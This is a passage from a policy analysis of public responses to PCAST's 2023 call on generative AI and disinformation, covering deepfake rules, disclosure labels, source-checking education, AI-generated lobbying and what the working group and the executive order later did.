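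These proposals conflict with the constitutional protection of most disinformation, which Public Knowledge had stressed. The government can punish fraud and defamation, but it generally cannot punish a statement just because it is false. This limit is also practical, because to enforce a general duty of truth, officials would have to decide what is true in political disputes, including disputes about their own conduct. A cap on AI content would be even broader than a ban on falsehood, since it would restrict accurate posts too. Enforcing the cap would also require identifying which posts AI wrote, which detectors cannot do reliably.

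Respondents who wanted firm rules proposed prohibiting particular harmful acts instead of falsehood in general. Accountable Tech named three: distributing sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent, deliberately deceiving people to keep them from voting, and impersonating someone to gain a benefit or to injure or defraud others. In each case a court can look for a victim, and in the last two also for intent, without ruling on a political argument.

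Public Citizen answered the objection by narrowing its definition of a deepfake. Its proposed ban would not apply to media with a prominent notice that AI had generated them, and lawmakers could make an exception for parody. It argued that a video does not deceive viewers who know it is synthetic. In July 2023 it had asked the FEC to apply the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to deepfakes in this way. But the existing ban does not cover independent political committees such as super PACs, or outside groups such as trade associations, so a complete ban would require a new federal law.

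This works for a fabricated video of a candidate, but it is less convincing as a defence of Public Citizen's broader rule that people must disclose all AI-generated content, including text. Public Citizen admitted that some people would evade the rule, but still wanted it because most people and businesses obey the law and early habits matter. But while propagandists would leave the label off, honest citizens who asked a chatbot to improve the grammar of a truthful letter would have to include it, and readers may take it as a sign of insincerity.

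As part of its narrower approach, Public Knowledge suggested requiring platforms to assess risks, explain their algorithms, give qualified researchers access to data, and offer users due process when removing their posts. These rules would regulate how companies behave but let them decide what content to allow. Such rules are easier to defend in court than restrictions on content, but they take longer to help the victim of a particular fake.

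Moderation by private companies can also silence people. The Leadership Conference and ADL wanted platforms to use AI to find malicious content, but warned that existing tools had wrongly flagged posts by activists and minority groups. They asked for outside audits, access for independent researchers and continuous checks for bias. They also wanted the government to support collaboration with industry and civil society, although a federal judge had restricted the administration's contacts with platforms in *Missouri v. Biden*. The order was on hold when they wrote, and they thought it might make an exception for efforts against voter suppression anyway.

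### Data voids and the teaching of source-checking

Francesca Tripodi and Justin Reich proposed two measures that do not require removing posts. Their letter to PCAST described disinformation as a social problem because people generate, interpret and share it. They argued that removal often comes too late, citing a study of Facebook in the context of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which found that moderation disrupted less than 1% of engagement with misleading content.

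They first proposed early detection of data voids, which are search topics with little or no reliable content. A propagandist can exploit a void by publishing pages tagged with an unusual phrase and then urging people to look it up and judge for themselves. The search engine returns the propagandist's pages because it has little else to show. Searchers feel they have reached the conclusion on their own, so they hold it more firmly. Tripodi calls this the "IKEA effect of misinformation", after the finding that people value furniture more when they have assembled it themselves. Generative AI makes data voids easier to exploit because it can quickly produce websites that look like genuine news outlets.

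If researchers could identify the phrases before they became widespread, journalists, teachers, politicians and Wikipedia editors could publish reliable material in time. Tripodi's early research indicated that the tools Wikipedia uses against vandalism might reveal which phrases manipulators are organising around. Wikipedia is useful for this because search engines draw on it for the short answers they display above their links. The two asked for more resources to develop such tools but did not specify an amount.

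The proposal avoids the free-speech objection because it adds information without removing any. Its weakness is that a careful article takes hours or days to write, while a propagandist can invent another phrase in a minute. When an event has only just happened, there may be no reliable facts to publish. An article can also draw attention to a phrase that would otherwise have been forgotten.

Their second proposal was to teach people to check sources. Researchers at Stanford had worked with Reich's laboratory at MIT on a free curriculum called Civic Online Reasoning. One of its central techniques is lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what others know about its publisher, instead of studying the page for clues. Tripodi and Reich cited studies of adults and of middle school, high school and university students in the United States, Canada, Sweden and India.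 All the studies found that focused teaching could improve people's skills. Teachers and others had downloaded the curriculum more than 250,000 times in 30 months.

Tripodi and Reich gave the most detail about a 90-second video called *Can You Spot Misinformation?*. They and their colleagues tested the search skills of 822 people before and after they watched it. Scores improved significantly (p < 0.001), and more than 76% of the participants found the video useful and engaging. Tripodi and Reich concluded that "short, engaging, interventions can have big impacts".

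The word "big" goes beyond the evidence they presented, because they reported no scores from before or after the video. A low p-value means only that random variation alone would rarely produce a change of that size, and with 822 people, even a small change meets this standard. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the average gain need only be about 0.11 times the standard deviation of the individual gains. If that standard deviation were two points on a ten-point test, an average gain of a quarter of a point would be enough.

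They also didn't describe a control group. People often do better on a second test because they have practised or worked out what the examiners want, so the video may not have caused the whole improvement. A comparison group that took both tests but watched an unrelated video would have shown how much of the gain came from practice. The letter doesn't mention a later test either, so the result is good evidence that people did better immediately afterwards, but not that they remembered the lesson a month later or used it outside a test. There is stronger evidence for the longer courses.

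Public Citizen doubted that the public should learn to look for AI-generated manipulation. It argued that as the technology improved, most people would be unable to tell synthetic from authentic material, and that constant suspicion could lead them to reject true information. It supported critical thinking and media literacy in general but considered disclosure a better protection.

This is a good argument against lessons on spotting odd blinking or strange lighting, signs that Venkata recommended detection software look for. It is weaker against lateral reading, because someone who checks who published a claim does not need to know whether AI wrote it. Teachers can also measure the danger Public Citizen described by including accurate items in their tests. If a course made students distrust everything, their scores would rise on the false items and fall on the accurate ones.

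The remaining answers to question 5 were mostly about who should do the teaching. Venkata wanted special workshops for political and business leaders, Rastogi suggested school curricula and company training, and the Leadership Conference and ADL asked for federal grants and training in several sectors. None of them specified which lessons work, and Tripodi and Reich warned that most of the search strategies schools then taught were outdated and ineffective.

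### Hearing citizens through the noise

In answer to question 4, Public Knowledge warned that AI-generated noise could drown out citizens. AI systems could imitate people in lobbying campaigns, overwhelm agencies with comments, and distort politicians' impression of public opinion with letters and opinion articles written for different outlets. They could also make a lobbyist appear to have expertise that normally takes years to acquire. Wealthy interests would gain most, because lobbying is most effective with money behind it. Public Knowledge gave no example of a consultation that AI had already overwhelmed.

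The same tools could help ordinary people write persuasively and find research that supports their position, and agencies could use them to sort and analyse the replies. A rule against AI-assisted letters would therefore also take help away from citizens who write poorly or have little time. Public Knowledge insisted that solutions preserve these benefits but did not propose a specific way to separate them from the abuses.

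Venkata recommended verified identities, platforms where representatives could be sure whom they were dealing with, and more town hall meetings. Public Citizen opposed new barriers to commenting on proposed regulations because it knew from experience that even modest extra steps dramatically reduce participation. It feared that such barriers would stop more real people than malicious users of AI. It wanted a binding principle that only real people may submit comments, and a requirement to disclose AI-generated text.

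Which of them is right depends on how officials use the messages. An agency that reads comments for new facts and arguments loses little by receiving the same argument 10,000 times, provided it can group the copies. The problem is much bigger for a legislator who counts letters to learn what constituents want, because every invented constituent changes the count. A rule without an identity check is weak protection for that count, since anyone willing to invent a person will also claim the person is real. But Public Citizen also valued form letters as a sign of broad support, which they can be only if officials can trust the number.

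Other proposals would change the channels that citizens and government use to communicate. The Leadership Conference and ADL wanted platforms to rank genuine human engagement above AI-generated spam and to rebuild the safety teams that many had cut. They also asked the administration to make it easier for constituents to reach lawmakers without social media. Accountable Tech suggested verifying official messages and alerts so that citizens can tell when they really come from the government. Governments could do this more easily than they could verify citizens, because there are far fewer official senders and they don't need anonymity.

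Susan Ariel Aaronson, Adam Zable and Valerie Reyna used the question to raise a different problem in their letter to PCAST. Governments had rarely asked the public about AI policy, or listened when they did. Aaronson and Zable had examined 68 countries and the European Union to see how they involved citizens in writing national AI strategies. Their results, as of October 2022, were:

| | Number | Share of those with a strategy |
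|---|---|---|
| Had an AI strategy | 43 | 100% |
| Tried to engage citizens directly | 18 | 42% |
| Issued an open invitation to comment | 13 | 30% |
| Gave evidence that comments shaped the final text | 4 | 9% |

The United States was not among the four. Few people commented anywhere, and those who did already knew a lot about AI. The study measured only documented influence, so it would have missed any suggestion a government adopted without acknowledging it. Still, it suggests that a lack of public comment and indifference from officials may threaten democratic participation as seriously as machine-generated text does.

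The three respondents recommended citizens' assemblies as a remedy. The European Union had held a series of them on virtual worlds, in which participants spent several weekends learning about the technology and then developed recommendations in organised discussions. The respondents thought the United States could do the same for generative AI, together with research institutes or companies such as Meta. Automated letters cannot flood an assembly, because the organisers know who is taking part. But an assembly includes few people, officials can ignore its recommendations as easily as comments, and a company that helps run it has an interest in what the participants learn.

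The respondents' proposal that companies disclose their training data would also give assemblies information they need about the systems they discuss. The respondents argued that investors need to know how a company obtains and uses its data, since incomplete or unfair data can create substantial risks. They also wanted board members and senior managers to oversee the company's use of AI. They proposed federal grants for research on how to explain AI risks to the wider public and how to train teachers to cover data rights, because the federal government cannot set school curricula.

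The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) also called for real participation in the working group's own process. In its preliminary statement, it promised to give detailed answers later (*President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and Generative AI*). It said little about companies beyond asking the group to review its complaint about OpenAI. CAIDP had filed that complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), with the FTC in March, citing an international principle that those who develop and use AI should respect the rule of law and human rights. It also recommended the Universal Guidelines for AI as a basis for policy.

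CAIDP also asked the group to make the comment process meaningful, respond meaningfully to the proposals it received, and avoid a "balancing" framing. PCAST had written in the call that a balance should be found between encouraging innovation and limiting harm. CAIDP presumably objected because this wording can suggest that rights can be traded for faster progress.

CAIDP cited passages from the Federal Advisory Committee Act to support its case. One requires the president or a delegate to report to Congress within a year of a presidential advisory committee's public report, with either proposals for action on the committee's recommendations or reasons for inaction. This requirement does not cover letters the committee receives. Another passage lets interested persons file statements with a committee but does not require the committee to answer them.

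## What did the working group do with the answers?

The working group's one known report, which PCAST approved in April 2024, is about AI in scientific research. None of its recommendations deals with political disinformation, deepfakes or mail to elected representatives. PCAST did not mention the call or the comments in its cover letter, executive summary, introduction or acknowledgements. Judging from the people it consulted, the group pursued its original questions for a time, but with experts it chose itself.

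### The panels of May 2023

The consultation began at PCAST's public meeting on 19 May, six days after the call, with two panels of three speakers each, the first on science. According to PCAST's minutes, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia described AI weather forecasts that ran about 45,000 times faster than existing models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, presented AlphaFold, which had predicted the structures of all 200 million known proteins. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford spoke about computer vision and about human biases that AI can amplify.

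The second panel, on society, came closer to the five questions. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan reported that ChatGPT had cited nonexistent articles and invented a sexual harassment scandal about a law professor. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, spoke mainly about wages and inequality, but he also warned of a feedback loop in which chatbots' mistakes spread through posts and articles and then become training data for the next models. He wanted AI systems to give reliability scores and accurate sources, which he thought the language models of the time could not do.

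Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, addressed the subject of question 4. She recalled a federal consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, in which only 6% of the comments were unique. Her team had trained an earlier version of ChatGPT on students' advocacy letters and used it to write to members of Congress and 7,200 state legislators about guns, health and schools. Few legislators replied. The minutes give no comparable figure for letters written by people, so the low response does not show whether the legislators' staff noticed anything odd.

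Kreps had also found that most people could not tell AI-written text from human text, and she feared they might stop believing anything they read. She suggested telephoning representatives, which she considered safer than email despite voice clones. She also suggested using AI to identify inauthentic messages and summarise correspondence. Such a filter would make the same kinds of errors as the detectors that respondents later discussed.

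The minutes do not mention the call, and their record of the discussion after each panel gives only the moderator's name. In a closed session the members identified "key take-aways" from the meeting, but the minutes do not list them.

### From the call to the executive order

PCAST held three more public meetings in 2023, none of them about generative AI. Its *2023 Meetings* page lists sessions on nanotechnology, patient safety and public engagement with science in July, the social sciences in September and groundwater in December. The working group had said it might invite contributors to present their ideas, but the page lists no known respondent as a presenter. An invitation to a private meeting would not appear there.

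*PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research* (McKenzie, 2024) includes a photograph of PCAST members briefing President Biden about AI in September 2023. The council met him in San Francisco on 27 September, eight weeks after the deadline for comments, so the working group could have told him what the public had written, though the timing doesn't show that it did. Arati Prabhakar, director of OSTP and co-chair of PCAST, later recalled that the council had met the president in 2023 to discuss how AI was transforming research, but she did not specify whether she meant this meeting or the one in April. If she meant September, the group had turned its attention to research before anyone instructed it to write about that subject.

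On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, in which he gave PCAST 180 days to report on the potential role of AI in research on major societal and global challenges, including obstacles to its use and practices for using it responsibly. The deadline fell on Saturday, 27 April 2024. The council approved the report on 23 April and published it on Monday, 29 April.

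The order explains the report's subject. It also left less use for a separate PCAST report on deepfakes, because Biden assigned content authenticity to other parts of the government. But it did not forbid such a report, and the group had issued its call without any order from the president. Ninety days passed between the deadline for comments and the order, a short time to write a draft and put it to a public vote. The council may also have helped choose its own assignment, since one of its co-chairs ran the White House science office.

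By April 2024 the Working Group on Generative AI had become the Working Group on Artificial Intelligence. All nine original members remained, and John Banovetz of the manufacturer 3M had joined them. PCAST's slides for the vote have the wrong year on the title page. It is dated April 2023, before the group published the call, but the slides describe the October 2023 order.

### The report on AI in research

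In PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024), the council argued that AI could greatly accelerate science if human experts supervise it and check its results. It discussed seven fields, including materials, semiconductor design, climate and the social sciences, and made five recommendations:

1. Expand the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power, data and AI models.
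2. Give approved researchers secure access to more federal data.
3. Support AI research that brings together universities, companies and government laboratories.
4. Make responsible use of AI part of every stage of research, for instance by requiring plans for it from researchers who receive federal funds.
5. Encourage scientists to experiment with AI assistance in their work.

PCAST explained in the introduction that it had left out the broader effects of AI, including "authenticity of content such as images or video", because other reports and actions under the order would cover them.

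The council did consider how several of the call's questions apply to science. It worried about synthetic data, which AI systems generate to supplement real measurements, and wanted researchers to label it permanently and agencies to fund tools that distinguish it from real data. The council expected AI to help detect manipulated images and plagiarism in scientific articles, and it wanted universities to teach young scientists to verify what AI tools produce. It also imagined chatbots through which the public could comment on research and influence its hypotheses. Its warnings about malicious use were mostly general, although it asked for closer supervision of some dangerous pathogen research.

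The discussion before the vote was similar. According to PCAST's minutes, Terence Tao began by noting that the president had asked other agencies and groups to examine the effects of AI outside research. Bill Dally pointed out that developers can sign open models cryptographically, so users can tell whether anyone has altered them. Supporters of provenance records use the same technique for photographs. Eric Horvitz stressed that scientists need to know where the information behind an AI system's conclusions comes from.

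Saul Perlmutter came closest to addressing question 5. He wanted people to learn to think clearly in daily life as well as in science, and described courses in which students solve a problem with AI and then discover the mental traps they fell into. In the minutes, no member mentions the public's 2023 comments. The vote was unanimous. The meeting lasted an hour, including two minutes for a member of the public to speak on a subject not recorded in the minutes.

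The White House's *Readout OSTP NSF PCAST Event on Opportunities at the AI Research Frontier* (2024) describes a May event celebrating both the report's release and the first awards under the NAIRR pilot. The pilot was already running when PCAST recommended expanding it, so the awards are not evidence that the report changed policy.

### The experts the group consulted

PCAST listed 18 outside experts in an appendix to the report. Six of them were unusual choices for a study of AI in science but obvious ones for the questions in the call:

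- Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley who specialises in detecting manipulated images
- Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas at Austin who has written about deepfakes
- Andy Parsons, who directed Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative
- Andrew Jenks of Microsoft, who chaired the C2PA consortium for provenance records
- Jatin Aythora, director of research and development at the BBC
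- Justin Vail, a White House adviser on democracy and civic participation

Their presence suggests that the group worked on media authenticity, and perhaps on public engagement, before it turned to research. The slides list the physicist Eun-Ah Kim and two researchers from Caltech after the specialists in media and law. This order would fit a change of subject if the list is chronological, but it may not be.

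None of the sixteen people named in the eleven published entries is on the list or among the five colleagues whom PCAST thanked separately. (Anandkumar, from the May panel on science, is one of the five.) The list also shows no one as affiliated with Accountable Tech, the Leadership Conference or ADL. It may overlap with the Computing Community Consortium, because several of the experts are computing researchers.

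The appendix appears to include the group's earlier consultations, even though the report it belongs to is about research rather than disinformation. It lists none of the respondents, which is fairly good evidence that none of them presented ideas to the group. Members could still have read the letters.

The selection also gave the group a narrower range of advice than the letters did. Parsons, Jenks and Aythora all came from organisations developing or promoting provenance standards. Nobody on the list represented a civil rights or consumer organisation, the groups that had written most about harassment, voter suppression and barriers to participation.

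### Synthetic content in the executive order

Biden gave the Commerce Department most of the work on questions 1 and 3. In the same executive order, he told it to report within 240 days on ways to authenticate content, track its provenance, label AI output with watermarks or other signals, and detect synthetic material. The report also had to cover ways to stop AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent. The department then had to write guidance on authentication and detection, and the Office of Management and Budget had to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content they publish.

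NIST, part of the Commerce Department, released a draft of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* on 29 April 2024 and the final version that November. The report reviewed watermarks, metadata and detectors, and found that no single technique was sufficient. NIST invited public comments on the draft, so people who had written to PCAST could be heard again, but only if they knew about the draft and wrote again.

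This work addressed only part of the call. Technical guidance can help a newspaper sign its photographs or a company mark its chatbot's output, but it does little to help a legislator's staff find out what constituents think, and it doesn't settle how schools should teach people to check a source.

### Evidence for and against influence

The minutes, the slides and the parts of the report where PCAST credited its advisers contain no documented use of a comment, such as a citation, an acknowledgement, or a statement by a member of the group that a letter had changed a recommendation. The letters and later measures have several similarities, but most of the ideas were available earlier from another source.

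| Later measure | Similar proposal to the working group | Earlier or alternative source |
|---|---|---|
| PCAST: plans for responsible AI use, modelled on NIST's risk framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Vince Minerva's requirements for AI systems, drawn from the same two documents | The call, which mentioned both |
| PCAST: permanent labels on synthetic data | Public Citizen's rule that all AI-generated content be labelled | Research on "data pollution", which PCAST cited |
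| PCAST: more collaboration and shared resources for AI research | The Computing Community Consortium's emphasis on academic research | The NAIRR plan of January 2023 |
| Executive order: work on watermarks, provenance and detection | Several answers to questions 1 and 3 | AI companies' commitments to the White House of 21 July 2023 |
| Executive order: authentication of official government content | Accountable Tech's proposal to verify official messages | None as clear as in the other cases |

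The fourth row shows how timing can mislead. The order came about three months after the letters, but the companies had promised to develop watermarks or similar signals before the date of any of the eleven published entries. NIST's draft and PCAST's report came out on the same day because both offices were following the same order's timetable, not because they had used the same letters.

Accountable Tech's proposal is the most likely to have had an influence. The organisation sent it to a White House mailbox three months before Biden ordered something very similar, and the working group's experts included Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI. The idea could therefore have passed from the letter to the order. But official messages are an obvious place for a government to start, since it can sign them without anyone's permission, and officials could easily have thought of this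 without reading the letter.

The working group may have considered the public's answers even though it didn't acknowledge them. Advisers often absorb an argument and forget where they read it, and if a letter persuades them to drop a bad idea, the report won't show it. Still, PCAST named 23 outside advisers in its appendix and acknowledgements, and it could easily have added a sentence thanking the people who answered the call.

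### Since January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as part of Executive Order 14148. The unsigned chronology *PCAST* also records the revocation. PCAST had already delivered its report nine months earlier, but the revocation removed the presidential mandate for further work on synthetic content. Three days after the revocation, Trump established a new PCAST and made his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency one of its co-chairs.

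The call, comments and minutes are now in the Biden White House archive. According to a notice there, the material is "frozen in time" and some links may not work. PCAST had promised to post every public comment, but nobody will now add missing letters to those pages.

The Trump administration held a consultation for an AI Action Plan in early 2025. Respondents had until 15 March, and OSTP later published more than 10,000 comments together. Researchers can count and search these comments and compare them with the final plan. To do the same for the 2023 call, they have to gather responses from two sources: files that PCAST sorted by meeting, and letters on the respondents' own websites. OSTP (2023) had already promised to publish the answers to its request on national AI priorities in one place.

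Officials may not have considered every comment carefully, even though all of them were published. At five minutes per comment, one person would need about 21 working weeks to read 10,000 comments, and the administration released the plan less than 19 weeks after the deadline. A team could have read them all in that time, or officials could have used AI to sort them, as Kreps had suggested for legislators' mail.

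The subject had also changed. The law and policy site Just Security reviewed submissions from companies, research centres and other organisations, and identified the main themes as energy and infrastructure, state AI laws, export controls, adoption of AI, national security and copyright. Disinformation was not among them. Google accepted that some minimal disclosure about synthetic media might be justified but opposed broad, mandatory labels on the use of AI.
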